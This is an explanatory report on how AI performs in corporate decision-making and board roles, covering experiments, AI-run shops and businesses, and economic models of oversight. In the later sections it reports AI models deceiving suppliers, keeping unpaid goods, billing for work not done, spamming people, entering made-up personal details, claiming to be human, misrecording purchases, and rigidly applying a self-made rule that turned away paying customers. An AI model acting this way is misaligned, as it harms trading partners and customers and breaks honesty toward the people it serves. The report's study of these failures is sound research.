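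On average, those who used ChatGPT raised their forecasts by about $5.11, and those who talked to peers lowered theirs by about $2.20. Revising made the ChatGPT users' forecasts less accurate and the peer groups' forecasts more accurate.

The evidence is stronger for the effect on optimism than for the effect on accuracy. Random assignment makes it likely that the type of consultation caused the forecasts to diverge. But everyone was forecasting the same share, so the accuracy result depends heavily on how that share's price moved. If Nvidia's price had risen sharply that month, the ChatGPT users might have looked like the better forecasters.

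Çelebi also reports that ChatGPT made the executives more overconfident, citing as evidence that more of them gave forecasts with decimals. This is a doubtful measure, because someone who copies $142.35 from a chatbot may not be sure of it.

ChatGPT may have raised forecasts because it extrapolated from Nvidia's long rise. Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (2026) summarises a talk by the finance professor Clifton Green, whose research found that language models rely heavily on past returns when they rank shares by expected returns. Rewording the prompt reduced this reliance only modestly. The ChatGPT version in the Nvidia experiment also had no live market data, which a current system would normally have.

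The experiment didn't test executives who consulted ChatGPT and then talked to each other, as a board probably would. Discussion might have removed the extra optimism, or spread it if everyone came with a forecast from the same chatbot.

### When human adjustment helps

A field experiment in retail is better evidence on accuracy, because it covered 1,888 products rather than one share. For *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023) worked with a multinational consumer goods maker that used machine learning to forecast its sales through a large Chinese online retailer. They randomly assigned each product to one of three arrangements for 50 weeks: the AI made the forecast alone, experts could intervene in the two main steps of the six-step process, or experts could intervene in all six. The 15 experts each had more than four years' experience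 in online retail forecasting.

The results depended on how long the product had been on sale and how far ahead the forecast looked. Lower numbers mean smaller errors, and the two time horizons use different measures, so only the numbers within a row are comparable:

| Forecast | AI alone | Experts at two steps | Experts at all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established products, 13 weeks ahead | 1.59 | 1.35 | **0.78** |
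| Established products, 2 weeks ahead | 0.50 | **0.31** | 0.55 |
| New products, 13 weeks ahead | 1.05 | **0.92** | 2.23 |
| New products, 2 weeks ahead | **0.81** | 1.00 | 1.99 |

Full involvement by experts halved the error of the 13-week forecast for established products, but more than doubled the error at both forecast horizons for new products, which had been on sale for less than six months. Involving experts at only two steps made no clear difference for new products.

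Human judgment adds more where the AI has plenty of data, contrary to what many people would expect. Revilla and colleagues argue that this is because people also need a history to judge from. An expert who has watched a shampoo sell for three years can spot unusual sales, while one with six weeks of sales tends to see patterns in random movements. The AI can at least use data from thousands of other products. This is uncomfortable for boards because their biggest decisions, like new products, often have little history behind them. For example, a company may buy a large rival only once in ten years.

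The experiment's timing is a serious weakness, though. Revilla and colleagues analysed only the final week, in April 2020, soon after the pandemic had disrupted shopping in China. The experts knew about the lockdowns, but the model was trained mostly on data from normal times. People may therefore have looked more useful for established products than they would in an ordinary year. The experiment also had no forecasts by people alone, so it cannot show whether the best combinations of people and AI beat either alone.

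### When AI shares the decision

Zheng and colleagues' essay-ranking experiment, one of the few tests of a joint decision, gave an AI one vote alongside two teachers. In nine of the ten groups, the final ranking matched the AI's first proposal, but most of the agreement was there before the discussion began. Both teachers already agreed with the AI in one group, and one teacher did in seven others. The AI and one teacher made a majority, so the AI's ranking would have won in those eight groups even if nobody had changed their mind.

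The teachers who were outvoted provide better evidence of influence. In five of the seven split groups, the dissenting teacher adopted the ranking that the other two supported, and in the other two groups the dissenter moved closer to it. Dissenters often credited the other teacher's arguments, but one said she still disagreed after hearing her colleague and began to doubt herself only when she saw that the AI's ranking matched her colleague's. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this was conformity, and that the AI's training on about 1,000 essays made its ranking seem to represent many judges. A third teacher who shared the AI's opinion might have had a similar effect, but the experiment had no all-human groups for comparison.

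The study also can't show whether the AI's vote improved the decisions, because the rankings had no correct answer. However, some teachers said that senior colleagues usually dominate such meetings, and one thought the AI could help to challenge them. An AI that openly disagrees could be useful for the same reason on a board with a forceful chair. But only eight of the 20 teachers explicitly supported giving the AI an equal vote.

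Several AIs that agree can also pressure people to conform. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports an experiment in which people decided more accurately with advice from three AIs than from one, but five brought no further benefit. People relied too much on the AIs when they were unanimous, and a dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform. A board that consults three models should therefore see their disagreements as well as their average.

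#### Sharing by weight

When people and AI share a decision by averaging their estimates, the average can be more accurate than either estimate alone, but only if the weights reflect how accurate each of them is. Suppose a board and an AI each estimate the profits of a company the board may buy. Neither tends to guess too high or too low, their errors are unrelated, and the board is typically off by $15 million and the AI by $5 million.

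| Weight on the board's estimate | Typical error of the combined estimate |
|---|---|
| 0% | $5.0 million |
| 10% | $4.7 million |
| 50% | $7.9 million |
| 70% | $10.6 million |
| 100% | $15.0 million |

Giving the board's estimate a small weight improves on the AI alone, because some of their errors cancel out. With the 70% weight that managers tend to prefer for people, the combined estimate's error would be more than twice the AI's. If the two errors were swapped, so that the board was more accurate, a 70% weight on its estimate would give a typical error of about $5.7 million, close to the lowest possible. A company that doesn't know how accurate each side is can't tell which case it is in. Combining the estimates also helps less if the board has read the AI's analysis before making its own estimate, since the two will then tend to make the same mistakes.

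#### Sharing by dividing the work

People and AI can also share a decision by each doing the part they do best. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 review assigned separate parts in advance. Their average result was 0.22 better than the better of the two alone, but that average comes from only four effect sizes and could easily be chance. In the 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found that some division of labour was associated with better results by both tests. This is promising, but the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks to split.

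### From short tasks to boards

These experiments are a better guide to the kinds of mistakes directors might make with AI than to how often they would make them. Most participants worked alone on short tasks with a known answer, whereas directors discuss a decision with colleagues, may spend weeks on it, and often disagree about what would count as success.

Some of these differences should protect boards. Directors have time to check, and their reputations and legal duties give them reasons to do so. They can also challenge one another, as the executives who discussed Nvidia did. But many directors now prepare with AI, and if they all read the same AI summary, they may all miss the same problem. Discussion can correct an error only if someone has noticed it or has different information.

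Boards' biggest disadvantage is slow feedback. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people questioned wrong advice far more often when they received rewards for accuracy and immediate feedback on each answer. A board may wait five years to learn whether an acquisition was a mistake, and by then several directors will have left and the company will have replaced the AI. Directors would therefore have little chance to learn when to trust it.

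The experiments also can't show how much people add to the strongest current AI. As AI improves, it will outperform people working alone on more decisions. In the experiments, people gained the most from AI advice on decisions of this kind, but the combined result was worse than the AI's own. Whether this applies to board decisions depends on how well AI makes them by itself.

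## How well does AI decide on its own?

AI working alone has beaten experienced managers at forecasting which ventures will raise the most money, but it has lost money on almost every real business it has run. Nobody appears to have compared the outcomes of an AI's decisions with those of a real board's. Each available test covers part of the job, such as discussing a case, choosing between investments or controlling spending.

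### One AI board against six human ones

*Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* (Yakubovich, Shekshnia and colleagues, 2025) compared six boards of human executives with one board of AI chatbots on the same business case. The researchers came from INSEAD's corporate governance centre and the Wharton School's Mack Institute. According to INSEAD's summary, several AI agents simulated a board by following standard board procedure and interacting through a structured memory system.

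Independent human experts and AI assessors rated the boards on eight criteria: decision quality, how practical the decisions were to implement, collective learning, directors' participation, use of facts, fairness and inclusiveness, depth of exploration, and the chair's performance. Stern (2026) reports in *Aye, robot* that the AI board did better on almost all of them. Assessors said the human boards went over the options repeatedly without settling on a clear strategy, rarely set concrete targets and made little use of the papers they had received beforehand. The AI board reached clear resolutions, cited figures from the papers and planned for contingencies. It was weaker on the informal and interpersonal aspects of governance, such as building trust.

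The AI's better use of the board papers is probably a real advantage, because real directors also arrive without having read everything. The rest of the result is harder to apply to companies. Assessors judged the discussion, and nobody carried out the decisions, so a clear, well-documented plan could have scored highly even if it was wrong. Some of the criteria also favor AI. For example, an AI chair can easily give every agent a turn to speak. Balanced participation matters on a human board because a quiet director may know something the others don't, but AI agents that have all read the same papers gain much less from it.

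There was also only one AI board. If all seven boards were equally good, it would still have a one in seven chance of coming first. Its lead on many criteria is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the scores came from the same meeting, and an assessor impressed by a board's clarity may also rate it generously on everything else. The researchers could have learned more by running the AI board twenty times on the same case. If it had recommended a different strategy each time, its clear resolutions would be much less reassuring.

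AI assessors might favour discussions written by AI, but this is unlikely to explain the whole result because the human experts also criticised the human boards' decisions. The article concludes that AI boards can serve as planning tools, for example by simulating a discussion before the real one, but will not replace human boards. Yakubovich told Stern he could not see when anyone would be sure that AI would act without major or obvious mistakes.

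### Forecasting which ventures will succeed

A forecasting contest provides better evidence on judgment, because the researchers could check the answers. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked AI models and people to predict which of 30 American technology projects would raise the most money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. All the projects had launched after the models' training data ended, and the researchers registered the predictions before the results were known, so no model could have remembered the answers.

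The AI models, managers and investors all worked from the same anonymous summaries of 30 projects. Each summary was about 500 words long and left out the money raised so far. Each of the 19 models compared every project with every other one twice, with the order reversed the second time. That made 870 comparisons per model, and a project's rank depended on how many it won. A group of 346 managers divided the same comparisons among themselves, with three per session. Three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects on paper, and were filmed doing so without the help of any technology.

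Csaszar and colleagues scored each ranking with Spearman's rank correlation, ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of projects and *d* is the gap between a project's predicted and actual rank. A perfect ranking scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0. With 30 projects, the formula also gives the typical size of a ranking error, which is shown in the third column:

| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Typical error | Pairs in the right order |
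|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 6 places | 79% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 9 places | 67% |
| The managers combined | 0.19 | 11 places | 56% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | 12 places | 52% |
| Random guessing | 0 | 12 places | 50% |

In NYU Stern's *Can AI Outperform Humans at Strategic Decision-Making?*, the best model clearly beat the managers. Its lead over the best investor is less certain, because the *p*-value was 0.063, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The paper makes this lead look bigger by saying that the investor was right about three times in five, when its detailed results give two in three.

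Comparing the best of 19 models with the best of three investors also favours AI, since a larger group will usually contain a luckier member. Most of the GPT-5 models scored between 0.67 and 0.71, which makes luck a less likely explanation. But their rankings were so similar that their scores are close to a single result repeated several times. A company could not have relied on picking a well-known model either, because the Claude models ranked near the bottom of the AI models despite being among the strongest on most common tests.

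The set-up may have put people at a disadvantage. They saw only summaries written by a GPT-5 model, which described the product, team and risks but left out the venture's name and the public's comments. The investors also could not look anything up, though they normally would before choosing. Still, directors often decide from a written summary.

The contest tested what Fama and Jensen call ratification, the choice among proposals that someone else has made. It did not test whether AI can come up with a good venture. Csaszar and colleagues describe critics who think this is the harder part of strategy, because a company gains an advantage by having a new theory of what customers will want, and a model trained on existing text may only recombine old ones. The contest also measured success by money raised within weeks, which may be a poor predictor of profits five years later. Kickstarter backers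 are consumers choosing gadgets, and a model trained on millions of product reviews may predict their tastes better than it predicts whether two companies will merge smoothly.

Combining human and AI forecasts did not beat the best model alone. NYU Stern warns of an "augmentation trap", in which human oversight makes good AI decisions worse. People similarly lowered the AI's score in the hotel-review experiment.

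### Simulated companies

From February to July 2024, 344 people played a game run at Cambridge in which they made the kinds of decisions a car company's chief executive faces. The simulation was based on real data about prices, sales and the wider economy. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, played the same game. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024) reports that GPT-4o did better than the human participants on profit and market share but coped badly with unpredictable shocks. After such shocks, the game's virtual board dismissed GPT-4o sooner than it dismissed the strongest human players.

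The researchers concluded that AI could not take full responsibility for a chief executive's job. They based this on a model that is now more than two years old, and one of them founded the company that designed the game. The weakness they found still matters to boards, because a crisis is when boards are most likely to take over decisions they normally leave to executives.

Current models manage simulated businesses for much longer. The start-up Andon Labs tests how AI behaves when it runs businesses. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It must find suppliers, negotiate, set prices and deal with late deliveries and dishonest sellers. GPT-6 Astra ended the year with an average of $15,515, the best result as of September 2026. The top score has been rising by roughly $800 a month.

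Some of the models made money by cheating. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), all three models lied to suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 once told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged about a fifth less than the model had really paid. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had invented the number on purpose.

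Under the models' instructions, only the final bank balance would count. A real company that lied would lose suppliers when they found out, and might face lawsuits. But Andon Labs found no lies by GPT-6 Astra, the model that made the most money.

### From an office fridge to shops

Real businesses have been much harder for AI to run than simulated ones. The longest series of trials began in 2025 with Project Vend, in which Anthropic and Andon Labs had a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Andon Labs later opened a shop in the same city and a café in Stockholm.

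| Trial | AI model | Financial result | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, first phase, 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Lost money over about a month | Selling below cost, giving discounts to anyone who asked |
| Project Vend, second phase, 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | Few loss-making weeks by the end | Believing customers' false claims, missing legal limits |
| Andon Market, San Francisco, 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No profit by August | Forgetting its own rules |
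| Café in Stockholm, 2026 | Google Gemini | No profit by November | Ordering too much, too little or the wrong things |

#### Project Vend

The shop in the first phase was a small fridge with some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers, while Andon Labs' staff did the physical work. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that Claude found suppliers for unusual requests and refused orders for harmful items, but traded poorly. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claude only promised to keep the request in mind. It told some customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It lost the most money by buying a lot of metal cubes, a running joke among the staff, and selling them for less than it had paid.

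The AI also failed to learn. An employee pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic staff made little sense when almost all the customers were Anthropic staff. The AI agreed and announced that it would end the discounts, but was offering them again within days. At one point it claimed to be a person and promised to wear a blue blazer and a red tie to deliver products.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports several changes made at once in the second phase. The shop got newer models, software for tracking customers and orders, a web browser, and an inventory that always showed what each item had cost. Anthropic also made the AI check prices and delivery times before quoting them, which was one of the most useful changes. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with losses largely disappeared.

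Better technology was only part of the reason. The customers, who were Anthropic employees, had also grown tired of pressing for discounts. When reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* took over the testing, they talked the AI into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The AI also had to check with a person before buying anything, so it never had full autonomy over purchases.

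For boards, the most relevant part of the second phase is the attempt to have one AI supervise another. Anthropic added an AI chief executive to set targets for the shopkeeper and approve its financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits. The chief executive ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its blind spots, and Anthropic thinks the business may have made money despite it.

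Fama and Jensen separate the people who propose decisions from those who approve them because their interests differ, but the shop's problem was that its two AIs made the same mistakes. For example, both were ready to agree to buy onions months ahead at a fixed price until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. A company that used one model both to prepare and to approve proposals would formally separate the two roles but catch few errors.

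By June 2026, Lukas Petersson, the chief executive of Andon Labs, doubted that humans could run the vending machine much better than AI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). He gave no profit figures, and his company has an interest in the answer. He conceded that AI performs best in simple operations. When *Fortune* staff sent another Andon Labs agent dozens of requests at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they weren't.

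#### The shop and the café

Andon Labs gave the AI running Andon Market $100,000 and a corporate card, and told it to make a profit. The AI designed the brand, chose the stock and hired the staff. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. The AI had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. People at Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. It then recommended dismissal, which they reviewed and carried out. The AI was an adviser in that decision, although Petersson describes these businesses as having no human decision-makers.

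By September the shop's balance had fallen to $60,000. Some of the other $40,000 presumably paid for fittings and stock, so it was not all a trading loss. But a local reporter, who was the only customer on a sunny weekday afternoon, found that revenue was far below the cost of running the AI, according to a report quoted on Slashdot.

The café in Stockholm opened in mid-April 2026 with a budget of about $21,000. Within a month it had made $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000, according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026). An early loss was to be expected, because setting up a café is expensive. The AI arranged the electricity, permits and hiring competently, but it was much worse at daily ordering. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, and some days it did not order bread in time for the sandwiches. *Our AI started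 a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the AI ordering 120 eggs for a café without a stove.

Andon Labs suspects that the AI forgot earlier orders once they dropped out of its context window, the amount of text it can consider at once. Such failures should become rarer as models and their record-keeping tools improve. The difficulty of finding customers may take longer to solve. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that the café was still making fewer than ten sales on most days in November, and that on many days the AI cost at least as much to run as the café took in.

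Neither business had a similar human-run shop for comparison. Many new cafés run by people also lose money, so the losses don't prove that a person would have done better with the same budget and location.

### Businesses that AI invented

In late 2026 Andon Labs also tested whether AI could choose what business to run. Three of the strongest public models each started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece. They had bank accounts, payment systems, web hosting and email, and could create further AI agents to help them. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that the contest began on 30 November. The results in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* show a loss for all 15 businesses, $2,742 in total before the cost of running the models:

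| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent the least. It applied a 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. Claude Fable 5.2 found real demand, mostly for funeral programmes and for reports builders need for permits, but it spent about $2.45 for every dollar it took in. Gemini 4 Neon needed the least human help, partly because it entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms.

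Ranking by profit over three days rewards caution, and few human founders would have made a profit that quickly either. Fable's 11 sales are arguably a better sign of business ability than Astra's smaller loss. A board that judged an AI by its first quarter's profit could make the same mistake and choose the system that did nothing.

An earlier trial produced worse behaviour. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), a start-up gave seven models $300 and a computer each, and told them to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing in 72 hours. One billed strangers $12,431 for work it had not done, and another collected the email addresses of about 780 job seekers and sent them spam. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices. Andon Labs' contest banned unsolicited messages, so the better behaviour there may be due as much to tighter rules as to better models.

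These failures are only a partial guide to how AI would do on a board. Directors normally consider proposals that others have prepared, which is closer to the Kickstarter contest than to ordering supplies for a shop. But a board also depends on information from people who want a particular answer. An executive who wants an acquisition has the same reason to mislead an AI director as Anthropic's employees had to mislead the shopkeeper, with far more money at stake.

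### Checkable and open-ended work

AI has improved very quickly at commissioned work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often assessors judge an AI agent's work on real paid freelance projects to be at least as good as a professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the measure, reported 2.5% for the best agent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

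Weeks later, the same model lost an average of $203 on each business it started. A freelance project comes with a client and a description of what to produce, while someone starting a business has to work out what people would pay for. Boards face the second kind of problem more often. For example, before a board can ask executives for a plan to enter the Indian market, somebody has to decide that India is the market to consider.

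Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. A task is verifiable if someone can reliably check the result, for example by running a program's tests. One likely reason for the gap is that developers can have a model attempt verifiable tasks repeatedly and reward the right answers, which they can't do with a merger.

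AI scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen even though people judge the projects, which suggests that progress doesn't require an automatic check. It may be enough that a competent person can recognise good work when it is finished. Many board decisions don't meet even that condition, since experienced directors can still disagree ten years after an acquisition closed about whether it was wise.

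### Why board decisions are hard to score

Boards make too few major decisions to measure their judgment precisely. Suppose 60% of a board's major decisions turn out well and an AI would achieve 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 350 decisions from each. A board that makes ten major decisions a year would take 35 years to make that many, and the AI would have changed greatly by then. The Kickstarter contest produced 30 outcomes within weeks, but even that was not quite enough to distinguish the best model from the best investor.

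Individual results are a poor guide to the quality of a decision because they depend partly on luck. Approving a new factory with an 80% chance of success may be an excellent decision, but one in five such factories will fail. A board judged by such failures would learn to avoid good risks, as would an AI trained on its record.

The company also sees the result of only one choice. If it buys a rival and profits fall, they might have fallen further without the purchase. Kickstarter forecasters could not change how much a project raised, but a board that believes an AI's optimistic forecast for a new business may give it more money and the company's best managers. That makes the forecast more likely to come true, so the AI could have a good record partly because people trusted it.

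Petersson recommends that companies let an AI run a "shadow copy" of the business and look for where it fails. This would quickly expose forgotten rules and impossible orders. It would work less well for strategy, because the shadow company has no real customers. If the AI launches a product that the real board rejected, nobody will find out how it would have sold.

A more practical test is to break a decision into forecasts that the company can soon check. Before an acquisition, the directors and the AI could separately estimate how many of the target's customers will leave within six months, when the regulator will approve the deal and how much the integration will cost. Ten deals with five questions each would give 50 answers, though answers about the same deal would tend to be right or wrong together. The company would learn whose forecasts to trust on those questions, but not whether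 it should have pursued the deals.

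## Who should have the final say, according to economic models?

Economic models generally favour giving the final say to whoever corrects the most errors for each new one they introduce. But the right to decide also affects how hard people work and what they tell each other. A company may therefore do better to leave a decision with a person even if the AI is more accurate. These models are theories rather than measurements of real boards, and they are mainly useful for showing which facts the answer depends on.

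### When human review reduces errors

Suppose an AI makes yes-or-no decisions and a person reviews them. The AI is wrong with probability *e*. The person corrects a share *c* of its wrong decisions but spoils a share *s* of its right ones. The error rate after review is *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*s*, so review helps only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *s*.

The left side is the errors that review removes, and the right side is the errors it adds. For a reviewer who corrects half of the AI's errors and spoils a tenth of its right decisions, the results are:

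| AI's error rate | Errors removed | Errors added | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5 points | 9.5 points | 12% |
| 10% | 5 points | 9 points | 14% |
| 30% | 15 points | 7 points | 22% |
| 40% | 20 points | 6 points | 26% |

This reviewer helps only if the AI is wrong more than about one time in six. So if the company upgrades its AI, the same person can go from useful to harmful while working just as carefully.

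*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) has an equivalent condition that is easier to check: when a person overrules the AI, the AI must be more likely to be wrong than right. A company can test this using only the decisions people changed, once it knows their outcomes.

The condition counts all errors equally, which boards shouldn't do. At a 10% error rate, the reviewer corrects 5 decisions in every 100 and spoils 9. If the 5 corrected decisions are acquisitions that would each have lost $20 million, and the 9 spoiled ones are deals that would each have earned $3 million, review saves $100 million and costs $27 million.

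A reviewer's *c* and *s* are not fixed either. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes a randomised experiment in which more than 1,300 teachers were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grading error when they believed an AI had made it. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) suggests that people might let an AI's errors stand because checking takes effort and may bring them little benefit. Suppose a director is five percentage points more likely to be right about a $100 million decision after working through it than after accepting the AI's answer. That is worth $5 million to the company. But if being right rather than wrong is worth $20,000 to the director, the extra work earns the director only $1,000, and accepting the AI's answer may be rational.

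The paper proposes a bonus for decisions that people make independently. The bonus might raise *c*, but it could also raise *s* if people overrule the AI to earn it. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) finds a similar conflict in its model, where the company wants people to put more effort into each project than they would choose to, even when they and the AI work together perfectly.

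A company can also have people review only some of the AI's decisions. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) ran an online fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy was to automate the confident cases and give people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. The table above shows why this can work. If the AI is wrong in 5% of its confident cases and 40% of its uncertain ones, with equal numbers of each, its overall error rate is 22.5%. Reviewing every case lowers that to 19%, while reviewing only the uncertain ones lowers it to 15.5%.

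Relying on an AI's confidence works better for thousands of similar purchases than for a board's few major decisions, because a company needs a long record to check whether that confidence matches how often the AI is right.

### Who should go last?

When people and AI both check a decision, the order matters. *Optimal Integration* (Zhong, 2025) models a decision that passes through several layers, each of which can correct errors and introduce new ones. A layer's quality is its ability to correct errors divided by the new errors it introduces, and the best order puts the highest-quality layers last.

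Quality is *c*, the share of errors corrected, divided by *s*, the share of right decisions spoiled. The person who corrects 50% of errors and spoils 10% of right decisions scores 5. An AI that corrects only 40% of errors but spoils 4% of right decisions scores 10. If 30% of the original proposals are wrong, and both keep the same rates in either order, the final error rate is 16.3% with the AI last and 18.3% with the person last.

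In this example, the AI should go last even though the person is better at catching errors. The person removes 8 points of error by going first, and the AI then removes about 6. Zhong likewise finds that the last layer may not be the one that reduces errors the most, because its main job is to avoid adding new ones. The order in the example should reverse if the AI changes more than 8% of right decisions to wrong ones.

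Ferreira and Li summarise Zhong's result as saying that AI is "typically best as the final decision-maker". Zhong more cautiously claims that generative AI is "more likely" to have that role, at the risk of hallucination (making things up). The result depends on AI having the better ratio of corrections to new errors, which a company would have to measure for each kind of decision. It also assumes that every decision is either right or wrong.

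People's effort also depends on their position. In Zhong's model, people in early layers put in less effort and focus on correcting errors, while those in later layers put in more and focus on avoiding new ones. Moving a person from last to first may therefore make them less careful.

### Why a company may leave the decision with a person

Someone has to find out what projects are worth before choosing between them, and people may do less of this work if the AI will decide anyway. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adds this problem to Aghion and Tirole's model of formal and real authority.

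In one model, a company gives either a manager or an AI the right to choose a project. One project is best for the company, another is best for the manager, and others are so bad that neither would choose without knowing which project is which. The AI has a fixed probability of finding this out, while the manager's probability depends on effort. The one without the right to choose can still report what it has found, and the other uses that report if it has learned nothing itself.

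Suppose the best project is worth $100 million to the company and the manager's favourite is worth $95 million. The manager gets half as much personal benefit from the best project as from the favourite. The AI identifies the projects 70% of the time. Without AI, the manager would work hard enough to identify them 80% of the time. The manager's success rate falls in proportion to the personal reward for identifying them.

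If the manager has the decision right, finding out which project is their favourite is always worth something, because they can choose it even when the AI recommends another. If the AI has the decision right, the manager's work matters only in the 30% of cases where the AI learns nothing.

| | Manager decides | AI decides |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's chance of identifying the projects | 52% | 24% |
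| Average value to the company | $83 million | $77 million |
| Average value if the manager's chance stayed at 52% | $83 million | $85 million |

The company earns more by letting the manager decide, even though the AI is more reliable and always picks what is best for the company. The last row shows that this is entirely because the manager makes less effort when the AI has authority. Athey and colleagues say the manager is then tempted to "fall asleep at the wheel".

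With these numbers, the AI would have to identify the projects about 94% of the time before the company should let it decide. But the result depends heavily on the manager wanting nearly the same thing as the company. If the manager's favourite project were worth less than about $81 million to the company, the AI should decide even with its 70% success rate.

A better AI can also make the company worse off. With no AI, the manager in this example produces an average of $76 million. An AI that identifies the projects only 20% of the time lowers that to $74 million, because the manager relies on it and it usually finds nothing. Athey and colleagues conclude that a company may sometimes prefer an AI that is less reliable than it could be. It may even prefer an "antagonistic" one, whose recommendations the manager dislikes enough to work harder to avoid them. This seems unlikely to last in practice,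 since executives who noticed it would probably use another AI.

Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* gives a more practical reason to choose a slightly weaker AI. If the AI uses information that the person doesn't have, the person is less likely to count the same evidence twice. A board could apply this by giving its AI customer data or competitors' accounts instead of the management report the directors have already read.

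Athey and colleagues deliberately leave pay out of their model. If a company could reward managers for what they discover, it might be able to give the AI the decision and still motivate them to make an effort. It is easier to reward a salesperson for finding customers than to reward a director whose best contribution was raising a doubt about a merger.

The loss of effort also makes the AI harder to supervise. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) connects Athey and colleagues' result with the problem of overseeing AI systems more capable than the people evaluating them. Managers who have stopped investigating projects will have trouble telling when the AI has chosen a bad one.

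A company can change who has the final say over time. Under the policy in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026), the company continually adjusts the AI's authority as it learns from the AI's record. This makes sense if results arrive quickly, but managers who expect to lose authority as the AI improves might be less willing to help it.

### When the chief executive consults AI privately

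In Ferreira and Li's model, a chief executive finds a possible deal, assesses it and checks whether the assessment is right. If it is wrong, the chief executive can ask the board for help or privately ask an AI. The board gives better advice, but asking for it reveals that the chief executive could not assess the deal. A "tough" board then dismisses the chief executive, because an average replacement would probably be better.

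Deals vary in difficulty and chief executives vary in knowledge, both spread evenly from 0 to 1. A chief executive assesses a deal correctly when their knowledge at least equals its difficulty, which happens 50% of the time. AI changes this in two ways:

- It makes the chief executive more skilled, multiplying their knowledge by α. The chance of success becomes 1 − 1/(2α), so α = 1.25 raises it to 60%.
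- It solves a share κ of the problems that the chief executive still cannot. If κ = 30%, it solves 30% of the remaining 40%, and the total rises to 72%.

The board could solve every deal, but helping distracts it from other work. In Ferreira and Li's numerical example, this distraction makes the board's help equivalent to solving 60% of the deals it receives. A chief executive who took the 40% of deals left unsolved to the board would reach the equivalent of solving 84% of all deals, so the company still wants the chief executive to ask the board rather than the AI.

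In Ferreira and Li's example, for a deal worth $100 million, the effort of finding it is valued at $2 million and keeping the job at $4.8 million. The company pays a bonus if the deal succeeds.

First, the bonus must make the search for deals worthwhile. Before AI, the chief executive can succeed half the time without the board, so the bonus has to be $2 million ÷ 0.5 = $4 million. With AI, it can fall to $2 million ÷ 0.72, or about $2.8 million.

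Second, asking the board for help must be worth the risk of dismissal. Before AI, the board's help raises the chance of a $4 million bonus by 60 percentage points, a gain of $2.4 million. That is half the value of the job, so the chief executive will ask as long as the chance of facing a tough board is no more than 50%. With AI, the board's help raises the chance of a bonus by only 30 points over the alternative, and the bonus is smaller. The gain falls to about $0.8 million, so the chief executive will ask only if the chance of facing a tough board is no more than 17%.

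| | Before AI | Chief executive has AI | Chief executive and board have AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success without the board | 50% | 72% | 72% |
| Value of the board's help, as a chance of success | 60% | 60% | 75% |
| Bonus | $4.0 million | $2.8 million | $2.8 million |
| Chance that the board is tough | 50% | 17% | 26% |

If the board stayed as tough as before, the chief executive would take problems to the AI instead. Shareholders therefore choose a friendlier board, and the chief executive keeps asking the board for help. In this version of the model, having the AI available weakens monitoring even though the chief executive never uses its answers.

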